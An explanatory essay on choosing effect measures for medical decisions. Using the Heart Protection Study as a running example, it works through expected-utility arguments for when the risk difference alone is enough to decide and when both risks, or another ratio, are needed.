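# Choosing an effect measure for decisions: when the risk difference is enough and when both risks are needed

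## Risks, effect measures and the decision they inform

An effect measure is a number that compares how often an outcome occurs with a treatment and without it. Medical researchers use several, and the same trial can look impressive on one and modest on another. In the Heart Protection Study, a standard example, investigators randomly assigned 20,536 British adults aged 40 to 80 who had coronary disease, other blocked arteries or diabetes to a daily dose of simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or to a placebo. The Heart Protection Study Collaborative Group (2002), in *MRC/BHF Heart Protection Study of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin*, reported that 14.7% of the placebo group and 12.9% of the simvastatin group died over five years. The drug therefore cut deaths by 1.8 percentage points, which is a 12.2% reduction from the placebo group's 14.7%.

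Both statements are correct. Suppose someone much like the participants has to decide whether to take the drug. Should they look at the 1.8 or the 12.2? Jäntgen's *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making* starts from the same trial and the same puzzle, and points out that they could instead look at the two percentages themselves. Together, the percentages always contain enough information about probabilities for a choice between the drug and the placebo. Anyone who has both can compute either summary, but nobody can recover both from one summary alone. The question is then whether having only a summary ever leads someone to make a worse choice.

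### The measures

The baseline risk, p0, is the probability of the outcome in a given group if it goes untreated. The risk under treatment, p1, is the probability of the outcome in the same group if it gets the treatment. Someone who knows both has full risk information. For deaths in the Heart Protection Study, p0 is 0.147 and p1 is 0.129. The usual effect measures are all functions of p0 and p1.

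| Measure | Formula | Deaths in the Heart Protection Study |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (as a reduction) | p0 − p1 | 0.018, or 1.8 points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / (p0 − p1) | about 56 |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 0.878 |
| Relative risk reduction | (p0 − p1) / p0 | 12.2% |
| Survival ratio | (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) | 1.021 |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 0.859 |

Many authors subtract in the other order, so a beneficial drug has a negative risk difference. Rounding also changes the results slightly. The raw counts (1,507 deaths among 10,267 people against 1,328 among 10,269) give an absolute reduction of 1.75 percentage points and a relative reduction of 11.9%.

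The risk difference and the number needed to treat give the same information. If 56 people take simvastatin for five years, on average one fewer will die, though we can't identify which person benefits. The risk ratio and the relative risk reduction are also equivalent, since the reduction is 1 minus the ratio. In relative terms, simvastatin prevented about one in eight of the deaths that would have occurred on placebo.

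The survival ratio is a risk ratio for staying alive. The chance of surviving the five years rose from 85.3% to 87.1%, a factor of 1.021. A drug company could truthfully advertise a 12% cut in the risk of death, while a critic could describe the same result as a 2% relative increase in the chance of survival. The size of the relative effect depends on which outcome is counted, a complaint that Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, trace to a 1958 article by Sheps, who asked whether to "count the failures or the successes". The risk difference avoids this problem because its size is 1.8 percentage points whether deaths or survivors are counted.

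Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of death were 0.147/0.853, or 0.172, on placebo and 0.129/0.871, or 0.148, on simvastatin. Dividing the simvastatin odds by the placebo odds gives the odds ratio, 0.859. Colnet and colleagues show that the odds ratio always equals the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio. When the outcome is rare, the survival ratio is close to 1, so the odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly agree. When the outcome is common, they differ more. If a treatment brings a risk down from 80% to 60%, for example, the risk ratio is 0.75 but the odds ratio is 0.375. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will then overestimate the effect. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for authors of systematic reviews,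 warn that this mistake is quite common in print.

Participants assigned to simvastatin took about 85% of it, and 17% of the placebo group were on a statin anyway. The p1 of 12.9% is therefore the risk among people offered the drug, and a person sure to take every tablet might expect to benefit more. The Collaborative Group estimated that assignment to simvastatin cut heart attacks, strokes and operations to restore blood flow by about a quarter, and that actual use would cut them by about a third. A person deciding whether to take the drug may want a different value of p1 from the same trial than a ministry deciding whether to offer it.

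### One number, many pairs of risks

A single effect measure does not determine the two risks. Higgins and colleagues note that a risk ratio of 0.75 fits both a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3%. Likewise, a risk difference of 2 percentage points could be a rise from 58% to 60% or a tripling from 1% to 3%. Colnet and colleagues give a real example, drugs for high blood pressure and the risk of stroke over five years. The risk ratio was 0.6 for patients with a baseline risk of 20% and for those with a baseline risk of 1.5%. Doctors would have to treat 13 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, and 167 in the second.

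The simvastatin figure of 1.8 points is just as ambiguous. In 1,000 people, it could mean that deaths fell from 147 to 129 or from 18 to none, and many people would regard those as different sorts of achievement.

Each possible trial result can be plotted as a point in a square, with p0 on the horizontal axis and p1 on the vertical axis. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is the line of no effect. Results with a risk reduction of 1.8 percentage points lie on a line just below the diagonal and parallel to it. Results with a risk ratio of 0.878 lie on a line through the bottom left corner, where both risks are 0, and results with a survival ratio of 1.021 lie on a line through the top right corner, where both risks are 1. Results with the same odds ratio lie on a curve that passes through both corners and is below the diagonal between them. The value of any one measure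 therefore narrows the possible results to a line or curve, but a decision-maker may need to know the exact point, which requires both risks.

Readers can usually work out both risks from the risk difference and the risk ratio. Since p0 − p1 equals p0 times (1 − risk ratio), dividing the risk difference by the relative risk reduction gives the baseline risk. For example, 0.018 divided by 0.122 is about 0.147. The exception is a treatment with no effect, where every baseline risk fits. The odds ratio is less reliable for this. A risk reduction of 1.8 points and an odds ratio of 0.859 fit a fall from 14.7% to 12.9% and a fall from 87.1% to 85.3% equally well.

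CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends giving both an absolute and a relative measure of effect for yes-or-no outcomes, but *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trial reports did so. In *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, Sprenger and Stegenga (2017) criticise the abstract of the Heart Protection Study for giving the death rates but only relative measures of effect. They are right about deaths, but the abstract ends with an absolute estimate for a broader outcome: five years of the drug would spare 70 to 100 people in every 1,000 a major vascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke.

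The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between outcomes within one trial. Simvastatin cut coronary deaths from 6.9% to 5.7%, which the investigators reported as an 18% reduction. This relative reduction is larger than the 12.2% reduction in deaths from all causes, but the absolute reduction is smaller, at 1.2 percentage points against 1.8. It has to be smaller if the drug also prevented a few deaths from other causes.

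### Persuasion and decision

Doctors and patients respond to the scale on which an effect is reported. Sprenger and Stegenga describe an experiment by Bobbio and colleagues that used data from the Helsinki Heart Study, a trial of another drug for preventing heart disease. Over five years, that drug had lowered the risk of a cardiac event from 4.1% to 2.7%. The experimenters presented this result to physicians as if it came from different drugs, one with a relative reduction of 34% and one with an absolute reduction of 1.4 percentage points. Physicians were much more likely to choose the first.

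This does not yet show that the physicians made an error. Nobody had told them the baseline risk, and without it they could not have worked out that the figures described the same result. Sprenger and Stegenga accept this objection and answer it with a study by Malenka and colleagues, who told patients that their risk of dying within a year was 50% and that a medicine would lower this risk by 50%. Only 28.2% of the patients concluded that treating 100 people would prevent 25 deaths, and 47.7% thought that it would prevent 50. So some people misread the relative figure even when they have the information to interpret it correctly. But these patients had to calculate the risk with treatment themselves. The study is therefore evidence against using the relative figure, but much weaker evidence about how people would choose if they saw both risks, 50% and 25%, side by side.

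A misleading measure is a bad one to report, but a clear measure could still leave out something the decision depends on. Whether it does is a question for decision theory, the study of how a person with given aims and beliefs should choose.

The standard account is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, or how strongly someone prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

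EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the person chooses A, U(o) is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. According to the theory, the person should choose the option with the highest total. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for walking dry without one. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, because it scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4.

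In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak offers a choice between $50 for certain and a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing. The flip is worth $50 on average, so a person who prefers the certain $50 is risk-averse over money, one who prefers the flip is risk-seeking, and one who is indifferent is risk-neutral. Expected utility theory explains the cautious choice by supposing that the first $50 adds more utility than the second. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1 and the flip has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. Buchak thinks this leaves out people who value every dollar equally and simply want a guarantee.

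On the standard account, the starting point also matters. The Encyclopedia retells an example of Daniel Bernoulli's from 1738, in which it is reasonable for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. Both men face the same possible gains and losses but start with different wealth, so someone who knew only the gains and losses could not advise them. Baseline risk might matter in a health decision the way initial wealth does here, and if it does, the risk difference alone will not be enough.

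Governments and health ministries choose for many people at once. To compare their policies, economists use a social welfare function, a rule that scores the outcomes of a whole population. Adler explains in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* that a utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being, while a prioritarian function first transforms each person's well-being so that a gain counts for more the worse off the person is.

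### When the risk difference may suffice

In a footnote to *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018) write that decision-makers would benefit from knowing both risks, so that they can weigh costs and benefits across different outcomes. But they suggest that the risk difference may be sufficient for someone "neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking over the relevant outcome", meaning someone whose preferences fit a social welfare function that increases linearly with the number of cases the policy averts. They add that people have used this as an argument for measuring effects on the additive scale. The paper is about predicting effects in new populations and doesn't develop the point further.

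That sentence refers to a single "relevant outcome", but drugs also have side effects. Its requirements about attitudes to risk and about the welfare function are two separate conditions. A ministry that knew exactly how many cases would occur under each policy would face no risk, but it could still value averting the first 10,000 cases more than the next 10,000 because the hospitals are full. The choice of cases averted as the quantity matters too, because it is already a difference between two totals. A planner whose welfare function depends only on that difference ignores the baseline even before considering risk, unlike a planner who cares about how many people fall ill. By assumption, the first planner values a fall from 147 deaths to 129 the same as a fall from 18 to none.

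Sprenger and Stegenga prove that the risk difference is enough for a treatment decision by a single patient who maximises expected utility, faces one binary outcome, and knows the treatment's downsides.

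## Why the risk difference is enough for one patient with two possible outcomes

Sprenger and Stegenga wrote their short algebraic proof for a good outcome, such as recovery. The version below is for a harmful one, such as death within five years, so the risk difference is the reduction p0 − p1.

A patient will either have the outcome, with utility U(ill), or avoid it, with utility U(well). The treatment has cost c1 and going without it has cost c0, both in units of utility. Sprenger and Stegenga use "cost" broadly, so c1 includes side effects and inconvenience as well as money. Often c0 is zero, but the alternative to the treatment could be another drug with its own costs.

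With treatment, the patient falls ill with probability p1 and stays well with probability 1 − p1:

EU(treat) = p1 × U(ill) + (1 − p1) × U(well) − c1

Collecting the terms that contain p1 gives:

EU(treat) = U(well) − p1 × [U(well) − U(ill)] − c1

The same steps for no treatment give:

EU(no treatment) = U(well) − p0 × [U(well) − U(ill)] − c0

Now subtract the last line from the one before it. U(well) cancels, which leaves:

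EU(treat) − EU(no treatment) = (p0 − p1) × [U(well) − U(ill)] − (c1 − c0)

The two risks appear here only as a difference. Treatment is better when the whole expression is positive, and because being well is better than being ill, we can divide by the square bracket without reversing the inequality:

Treat if and only if p0 − p1 > (c1 − c0) / [U(well) − U(ill)]

The right-hand side is the patient's threshold, the extra burden of treatment as a fraction of how bad the outcome would be. If the treatment is less burdensome than the alternative, the threshold is negative, and the patient should accept the treatment even if it works slightly less well.

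Suppose someone like the participants in the Heart Protection Study gives surviving the next five years a utility of 100 and dying a utility of 0, and taking simvastatin daily for those years lowers their utility by 1. The threshold is then 0.01. The drug lowers the risk of death by 0.018, so this person should take it. Calculating expected utility from both risks leads to the same choice. The risk of death is 12.9% with the drug and 14.7% without, so the expected utility is 86.1 with the drug and 85.3 without. If the drug had instead lowered the risk from 1.8% to zero, the expected utilities would be 99 and 98.2, which also differ by 0.8. Someone who finds the tablets twice as burdensome has a threshold of 0.02 and should decline the drug in both cases.

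The number needed to treat works equally well. A threshold of 0.01 means accepting the drug if doctors would have to treat fewer than 100 people to prevent one death. For simvastatin, they would have to treat about 56.

### What the proof assumes

Sprenger and Stegenga accept that patients may not know their costs and utilities, or may argue about them. Their claim is that once these are settled, the risk difference is the only further fact about probabilities that the choice requires. The proof depends on these assumptions:

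- The patient maximises expected utility.
- The outcome either happens or does not. Apart from costs, nothing else the patient cares about depends on the choice.
- The cost is the same whether or not the outcome happens, and the patient simply subtracts it. Otherwise, being well has the same utility with treatment as without it, and so does being ill.
- The patient knows the costs and the two utilities, and prefers being well.
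- The treatment causes the difference between p0 and p1.
- Both risks are this patient's own risks, and the measured risk difference is accurate.
- The patient is choosing between the two options that the trial compared.

The assumption that the patient knows the costs is stricter than necessary, because knowing their average is enough. Jäntgen remarks that Sprenger and Stegenga implicitly treat the patient as certain of the costs, but the published version of their article includes "expected harmful effects" among them. If a drug causes a rash in one patient in ten, the patient can subtract a tenth of the harm of a rash, provided the rash is as likely and as unpleasant for those who fall ill as for those who stay well. This condition often fails, since a side effect may matter more or less to someone who also has the disease.

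Sprenger and Stegenga call it a "significant idealization" to use the frequencies in a trial as the patient's probabilities. Parkkinen (2025), in *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, objects that they leave some assumptions unstated, including that the result applies to the patient at hand. This objection matters a great deal in practice, because few patients have exactly the same risks as a trial's participants. But the algebra still holds, so if the risk difference is correct for the patient, the baseline risk adds nothing to the decision.

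### Why the risk ratio is not enough

A patient who knows only the risk ratio can't apply the rule. For a harmful outcome, the reduction p0 − p1 equals p0 × (1 − risk ratio), so it also depends on the baseline risk p0. The person who rated the burden of the tablets as 1 needs a reduction of at least 0.01. With simvastatin's risk ratio of 0.878, the reduction is that large only if the baseline risk of death is at least about 8.2%.

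Jäntgen gives an example with a good outcome, where p0 is the chance of recovery without treatment, p1 is the chance with treatment, and the benefit is p1 − p0. The risk ratio is 1.25, and the patient should accept treatment if the benefit exceeds 0.1. If half of untreated patients recover, treatment raises the recovery rate to 62.5%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, so the patient should accept. If only 30% of untreated patients recover, treatment raises the rate to 37.5%, and the gain of 7.5 points is too small. The right choice differs even though the risk ratio, the costs and the utilities are the same in both cases.

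Sprenger and Stegenga generalise this. For a given ratio and threshold, they find the baseline at which the two options are equally good, which is 40% in Jäntgen's example. Treatment is the better choice if the baseline is slightly higher and the worse choice if it is slightly lower. Someone who knows only the ratio can't rule out either case.

The risk ratio sometimes leaves the choice open, but not always. Parkkinen notes that a risk ratio of 2 is compatible with risk differences from almost zero to 50 percentage points. The difference can't be larger, because doubling a baseline above 50% would give a probability above 100%. Likewise, a ratio of 1.25 can mean a gain of at most 20 points, from 80% to 100%. A patient whose threshold is a gain of 25 points can therefore decline the treatment on the ratio alone. No patient could accept a more burdensome treatment on the ratio alone, because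 the baseline risk, and therefore the gain, might be tiny.

The relative risk reduction fails in the same way. Sprenger and Stegenga mention that the odds ratio fails too but omit the proof, so here is an example. Simvastatin's odds ratio for death was 0.859, which is a reduction of 1.8 percentage points at a baseline risk of 14.7% but only 0.14 points at a baseline of 1%. A patient with a threshold of one point should accept the drug in the first case and decline it in the second. The survival ratio has the reverse problem, because the same ratio means a smaller benefit when the baseline risk is higher. At a baseline risk of 90%, a ratio of 1.021 is a benefit of about 0.2 points.

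A patient who knows the baseline risk and any one of these ratios can calculate the other risk and apply the rule, so the only problem with a relative measure is that it leaves out the baseline risk.

Jäntgen points out one exception. If both options cost the same, the threshold is zero and the patient should choose whichever gives the better chance, however small the advantage. The ratio is then enough, because it always shows the direction of the effect. Jäntgen thinks that treatments rarely if ever cost the same, but the ratio is also enough when the more effective treatment costs less. It is insufficient only when the more effective treatment costs more, which is usually the case with a new drug.

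### Treatments from separate trials

Often a patient has to choose between two drugs that no trial has compared directly. Suppose that in one trial 40% of patients recovered with drug A and 30% with a placebo, and in another trial 42% recovered with drug B and 35% with an older drug. Drug A has the larger risk difference, 10 percentage points against 7, so a patient who compared the risk differences would think A more effective, even though a higher percentage of patients recovered with B.

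The threshold rule still holds for the choice between A and B. The difference it requires is the one between recovery with A and recovery with B, and neither trial measured that. Jäntgen criticises Sprenger and Stegenga for overlooking this case. With some rearranging, the difference that the patient needs is:

(risk difference for A − risk difference for B) + (control risk in A's trial − control risk in B's trial)

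In the example, this is 3 points minus 5 points, so A is worse by 2 points. The two risk differences leave out the second bracket. Jäntgen considers what the patient might know about it.

| What the patient knows about the two control groups | Two risk differences | Two risk ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not enough | Not enough |
| Their risks are equal, but not how large they are | Enough | Enough only if the drugs cost the same |
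| Both risks | Enough | Enough |

A patient who knows nothing about the control groups generally can't decide with either kind of measure. Jäntgen says that these measures give no information at all about the difference, which is slightly too strong, because if a drug adds 60 percentage points to the chance of recovery, at least 60% of patients must recover with it. But few drugs have effects large enough for this to help.

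If the control risks are equal, the second bracket is zero and the patient can subtract one risk difference from the other. Risk ratios alone don't settle the choice. Jäntgen supposes that the ratio for recovery is 1.25 for A and 1.02 for B, and that A is costlier, so the patient should choose it only if it raises the probability of recovery by at least 0.15 more than B does. If 70% of patients recover in both control groups, A's advantage is 0.7 × 0.23, or about 16 percentage points, and the patient should choose A. If 50% recover, the advantage is 11.5 points and the patient should choose B.

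A patient who knows both control risks can use either measure to work out the chance of recovery with each drug, so the choice of measure no longer matters.

Jäntgen applies this to a dispute about trial design. Critics of placebo trials object that they withhold effective treatment from some participants, and that doctors want to know how a new drug compares with the drugs they already use. Jäntgen's analysis gives researchers another reason to care about the control, because two risk differences are comparable when both trials had the same one. A shared placebo would work as well as a shared older drug for this purpose. If trials reported the risks in each group, patients could compare the drugs whichever controls the trials used.

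This assumes that the risks in both trials apply to the patient. If A's trial enrolled sicker people than B's, no single patient faces both the 40% and the 42% risk, and comparing them would be a mistake. In the example, the control groups' risks differ because the groups received different treatments. If both trials had used the same placebo and still found different control risks, the difference would suggest that at least one trial's risks do not apply to the patient.

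### The case for reporting both measures

Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, argue that trial reports should generally give both an absolute and a relative measure. They were replying to Stegenga, who had written in an earlier article that researchers should always report effects in absolute terms and only sometimes in relative terms.

Stegenga called alendronate, a drug for weak bones, "barely effective", citing a trial in which 2% of women on placebo and 1% of women on alendronate broke a hip. Hoefer and Krauss reply that the trial was mainly about spine fractures, where the risk fell from 15% to 8%. The drug roughly halved the risk of both kinds of fracture, but the absolute reduction was 1 percentage point for hip fractures and 7 for spine fractures. Under the threshold rule, neither figure is large or small in itself. A broken hip is usually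 the more serious injury, so a patient could reasonably accept the drug for a smaller reduction in that risk.

Hoefer and Krauss's main example is a traveller going to a place with an outbreak of a rare disease that either kills people or disables them for life. Her doctor tells her that a vaccine would reduce her chance of catching it by 1.2 percentage points, but does not mention that the chance would fall from 1.5% to 0.3%. She might well decide that 1.2 points is not worth an injection. They think she would be much more likely to accept the vaccine if she also heard that it cuts the risk by 80%, and that she would be right to accept it.

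She would be right to, but not because of the 80%. Under the rule, she should have the vaccine as long as the injection is less than 1.2% as bad as the disease. The same would be true if the risk fell from 50% to 48.8%. If she refuses, her mistake is to compare 1.2 with 100 instead of with her threshold. Stegenga makes a related reply in *Red herrings about relative measures*. If the vaccine has no drawbacks for her, any plausible measure, including the absolute one, shows that she should have it. If it has drawbacks, only an absolute measure lets her weigh the benefit against them. He also objects to choosing a figure to steer patients towards the decision a doctor favours.

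Hoefer and Krauss give another example that is harder to answer this way. Suppose a vaccine against HIV were 95% effective. Far less than 1% of the general population becomes infected, so the absolute reduction for an average person would be tiny. That figure would mislead someone with a 10% chance of infection, whose risk would fall by 9.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to want the relative figure, but the example concerns people whose risks differ from those in the trial, and the proof assumes they are the same.

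Jäntgen replies to Hoefer and Krauss that a patient making a decision never needs anything from a relative measure that an absolute measure doesn't provide. This holds for a single trial and for each row of the table above. Jäntgen therefore doubts that researchers need to report both kinds of measure, and suggests that they always report either absolute measures or the risks in both groups.

That is correct if the choice is between one kind of measure and the other, but it is less convincing as an argument against reporting both. Unless the treatment has no effect, a reader can calculate both risks from the risk difference and the risk ratio. Someone choosing between A and B with no other information about the control groups could therefore calculate all four risks from the two pairs of measures, but not from the two risk differences alone. So Hoefer and Krauss's policy gives patients more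 information than Jäntgen's minimum does, but only because it is a roundabout way of reporting the risks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* guidelines they cite are more direct, since the editors ask for event counts or rates first and relative measures after them.

### Why risk aversion makes no difference here

The risk difference is enough for one patient with two possible outcomes even if the patient is risk-averse, in the standard sense of the term. Several writers on effect measures suppose that it is enough only for a risk-neutral patient. Similarly, Stegenga complains that Hoefer and Krauss ignored the decision-theoretic argument, and suggests they might object that some medical decisions involve such high risks that risk aversion makes the standard approach unsuitable.

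In the standard model described by *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023), expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and all caution comes from the curve of the utility function over prizes. In Buchak's choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $100, the possible prizes were $0, $50 and $100, and the cautious person valued $50 at more than half the value of $100. A curve needs at least three points, so with only two possible prizes the utility function can't produce this caution.

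Suppose the only tickets available pay either $100 or nothing. If a person's utility is the square root of the amount, $100 has a utility of 10, and a ticket with probability q of winning has an expected utility of 10q. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% adds 1, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%. For a risk-seeker whose utility is the square of the amount, each of these steps adds 1,000. The two people would disagree about many gambles with other payoffs, but for each of them, a ten-point increase in the chance of winning $100 is worth the same wherever it starts.

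Experimental economists rely on this result. To make participants behave as if risk-neutral, they can pay them in chances to win the larger of two prizes instead of in cash. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* explains that expected utility is then linear in the chance of winning, whatever the shape of the utility function or the size of the prizes. People follow the theory only in part. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* reports that participants were generally risk-averse over money, and that the procedure produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. These choices were about money, so they are weak evidence about how people treat a chance of dying.

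A patient with two possible outcomes is in the same position as the ticket holder, with staying well as the prize. On a graph, expected utility falls in a straight line from U(well) at a risk of 0 to U(ill) at a risk of 1. A patient who dreads the illness more has a steeper line and should accept treatment for a smaller benefit, but the line is still straight. Removing one percentage point of risk is therefore worth a hundredth of the gap between U(well) and U(ill), whether the risk falls from 99% to 98% or from 1% to zero. Anyone who thinks the last point is worth more has preferences that are not linear in probability. Such preferences depart from expected utility theory and are different from risk aversion over outcomes.

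This also shows why the comparison with Bernoulli's pauper fails. The pauper and the rich man would end up with different amounts of money, so their outcomes have different utilities. But two patients with different baseline risks face the same two outcomes, and only the probabilities differ.

In an appendix to *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) write that if utility is "risk neutral with respect to the number of survivors", a treatment that lowers the risk by one percentage point leads to the same decision whether the baseline risk is 1% or 99%. They conclude that for a patient with a "neutral risk posture", the risk difference is in theory the only input the decision requires.

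A planner may not be neutral about the number of survivors. Among 1,000 people, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 could survive, and the planner's utility could rise steeply at first and then level off. For a single patient, the number of survivors is 0 or 1, and any utility function over two values is a straight line. The conclusion is therefore true, but it doesn't need to be restricted to neutral patients, and a reader could wrongly infer from the restriction that a risk-averse patient has to know the baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues think the result is of little use because a patient usually has a trustworthy risk difference only by already knowing both risks, and then doesn't need the difference.

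Parkkinen writes more generally that relying on the risk difference assumes that expected utility "scales linearly with risk", so that a rise in risk from 5% to 10% matters as much as a rise from 35% to 40%. This is right, and the proof depends on it. For one patient with two outcomes, linearity follows from expected utility theory and requires no extra assumption about the patient's attitude to risk. Parkkinen is writing about public health, where linearity does have to be assumed because a planner's utility may not be linear in the number of cases. His advice to calculate each option's expected utility from the two risks is sound there, since it allows for any utility function. For a single patient, the risk difference already allows for any pair of utilities.

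Even for a single patient, linearity in risk is not quite enough. The lines for treated and untreated patients must also be parallel, so that the burden of treatment is the same at every level of risk and the baseline risk drops out. If a side effect is worse for someone who stays well than for someone who falls ill, the lines are still straight but have different slopes, and the patient needs both risks.

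## Side effects, money and health that count differently in different outcomes

The threshold rule subtracts the same treatment burden whatever happens to the patient, but many burdens depend on the outcome. If a drug causes fatigue, a patient who dies early has fewer years of it, and fewer years of tablets and blood tests, than one who survives.

### Burdens that depend on the outcome

Suppose a patient gives being alive a utility of 1 and being dead a utility of 0. The treatment has a burden of 0.02, but only survivors feel it, so a treated patient who lives has a utility of 0.98. Then:

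EU(treat) = (1 − p1) × 0.98

EU(no treatment) = 1 − p0

EU(treat) − EU(no treatment) = (p0 − p1) − 0.02 × (1 − p1)

The last line contains the risk difference, but it also contains p1 on its own, because the patient feels the burden only with probability 1 − p1. The same one-point cut in the risk of death can therefore be worth taking or not:

| Risk of death | Gain from the lower risk | Expected burden | Net |
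|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 0.010 | 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 | −0.0098 |
| 90% to 89% | 0.010 | 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022 | +0.0078 |

The patient should decline the treatment in the first case and accept it in the second. They would be indifferent if it reduced the risk from 51% to 50%. These choices maximise the patient's expected utility and don't depend on desperation or an unusual attitude to risk. At a baseline risk of 90%, the patient will probably die either way, so the treatment's burden counts for little because they probably won't live to feel it.

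Rearranging the inequality gives a surprising result. Treatment is better if and only if

(1 − p1) / (1 − p0) > 1 / 0.98 ≈ 1.0204

The left-hand side is the survival ratio, so here the survival ratio is enough and the risk difference is not. The person who rated the burden of the tablets at 2 on a scale of 100 needed the risk of death to fall by 2 points, so they had to decline simvastatin, which lowers it by 1.8. If only survivors bear that burden, they should just about accept, because simvastatin's survival ratio is 1.0211. If the drug had instead lowered the risk from 1.8% to zero, the same 1.8-point reduction, the ratio would have been 1.0183 and they should still decline.

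Other burdens fall only on people who suffer the outcome. A preventive antibiotic might make any infection that still occurs harder to treat. If this adds 0.02 to the harm of an infection whose harm is otherwise 1, the patient should take the antibiotic when p1/p0 is below 1/1.02, or about 0.98. The risk ratio is then enough for the decision, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth more at a low baseline risk than at a high one. A treatment may also combine both sorts of burden, such as an operation that hurts everyone and leaves survivors with a lasting disability. No standard measure is then enough, and the patient needs both risks.

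For many preventive drugs, ignoring the fact that these burdens count differently in different outcomes causes only a small error. If p1 is 5%, 95% of patients survive to bear the burden, so treating it as certain overstates it by about a twentieth. The error is much larger in intensive care or advanced cancer, where most patients may die whatever they choose.

### Paying for a lower risk of death

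Money can also be worth different amounts in different outcomes. Someone with no heirs who spends their savings is worse off for it only if they survive.

Economists represent this with two utility functions of wealth, u(w) for a person who is alive and v(w) for one who is dead. The second is the value of leaving a bequest. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, set out the usual assumptions: a person prefers being alive at any given level of wealth, and an extra dollar is worth more in life than after death. If someone can pay m to reduce their risk of death by r, the most they should pay leaves them exactly as well off as before:

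(1 − p0 + r) × u(w − m) + (p0 − r) × v(w − m) = (1 − p0) × u(w) + p0 × v(w)

For a small payment, u(w − m) is roughly u(w) − m × u′(w), where u′(w) is the value of one more dollar in life. The same approximation holds for v. Substituting both, and ignoring the tiny terms that multiply r by m, gives:

m ≈ r × [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p0) × u′(w) + p0 × v′(w)]

The numerator is the advantage of being alive, and the denominator is the average value of a dollar, given that the person might live or die. Baseline risk affects only the denominator. As it rises, the average puts more weight on v′(w), the value of a dollar if the person dies, which is smaller than its value if they live. The average dollar is then worth less, so the person should be willing to pay more for the same reduction in risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) named this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution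 of Risk and Wealth*. They note that a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

If money is worthless after death, v(w) and v′(w) are both zero, and the denominator is (1 − p0) × u′(w). Raising the baseline risk from 2% to 50% lowers 1 − p0 from 0.98 to 0.5, so the same cut in risk is worth 1.96 times as much. A person with $100,000 whose utility in life is the square root of their wealth should pay up to about $204 for a reduction of one in a thousand at a baseline risk of 2%, and up to about $399 at 50%.

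The effect is weaker for people who care about their heirs. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's worked case, an extra dollar after death is worth a fifth as much as one in life. With their utility function, a small cut in risk is worth about 1.6 times as much when the starting risk is 50% as when it is 2%. For a parent whose children depend on their income, an extra dollar may be worth more after the parent's death, and then the effect reverses.

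The formula also assumes a small payment. Large payments make people poorer, so each further dollar is harder to give up, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "high-payment" effect. They imagine 100 people among whom one death is expected, and compare the total the group would pay to reduce the risk if one person bore all of it or if more people shared it. When the risk is cut by a tenth, the total is highest if one person bears it all, but when it is cut by a quarter, the total is lowest in that case, because one person would have to find all the money.

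Insurance weakens the argument too. Pratt and Zeckhauser state a theorem that people's total willingness to pay doesn't depend on how the risk is distributed if they start with identical prospects and can insure fairly against every contingency, including turning out to be at high risk. In *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), Breyer and Felder likewise trace the original explanation to missing markets for annuities and life insurance. But real markets are far from complete, and someone who has just received a terminal diagnosis can hardly buy fair insurance against it.

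Even so, a health service shouldn't simply copy what dying patients would pay. Patients at high risk spend freely because their own money has lost value to them, but a public budget is everyone's money. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew their own wealth and risk. They would correct willingness to pay to remove the dead-anyway effect. If people are equally wealthy and the lives saved are of equal length and quality, the last dollar spent on each group should then buy the same reduction in risk. On this argument, baseline risk matters when patients pay for their own treatment but not when the public pays.

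Empirical studies support the assumption behind the dead-anyway effect better than they support the prediction. Hammitt (2022), in *Prevention, Treatment, and Palliative Care*, reports some evidence that money is worth more to people in better health, citing four studies from 1990 to 2013. Death is a more extreme case than illness, and the value of money after death depends on the heirs. The best-known evidence about choices at different baseline risks contradicts the prediction. Kahneman and Tversky discussed a game of Russian roulette in which the player can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun. People value removing the only bullet more than reducing four bullets to three. Yet if money is worthless after death and the player has the square-root utility above, they should pay 31% of their wealth to remove the only bullet and 56% to remove one of four.

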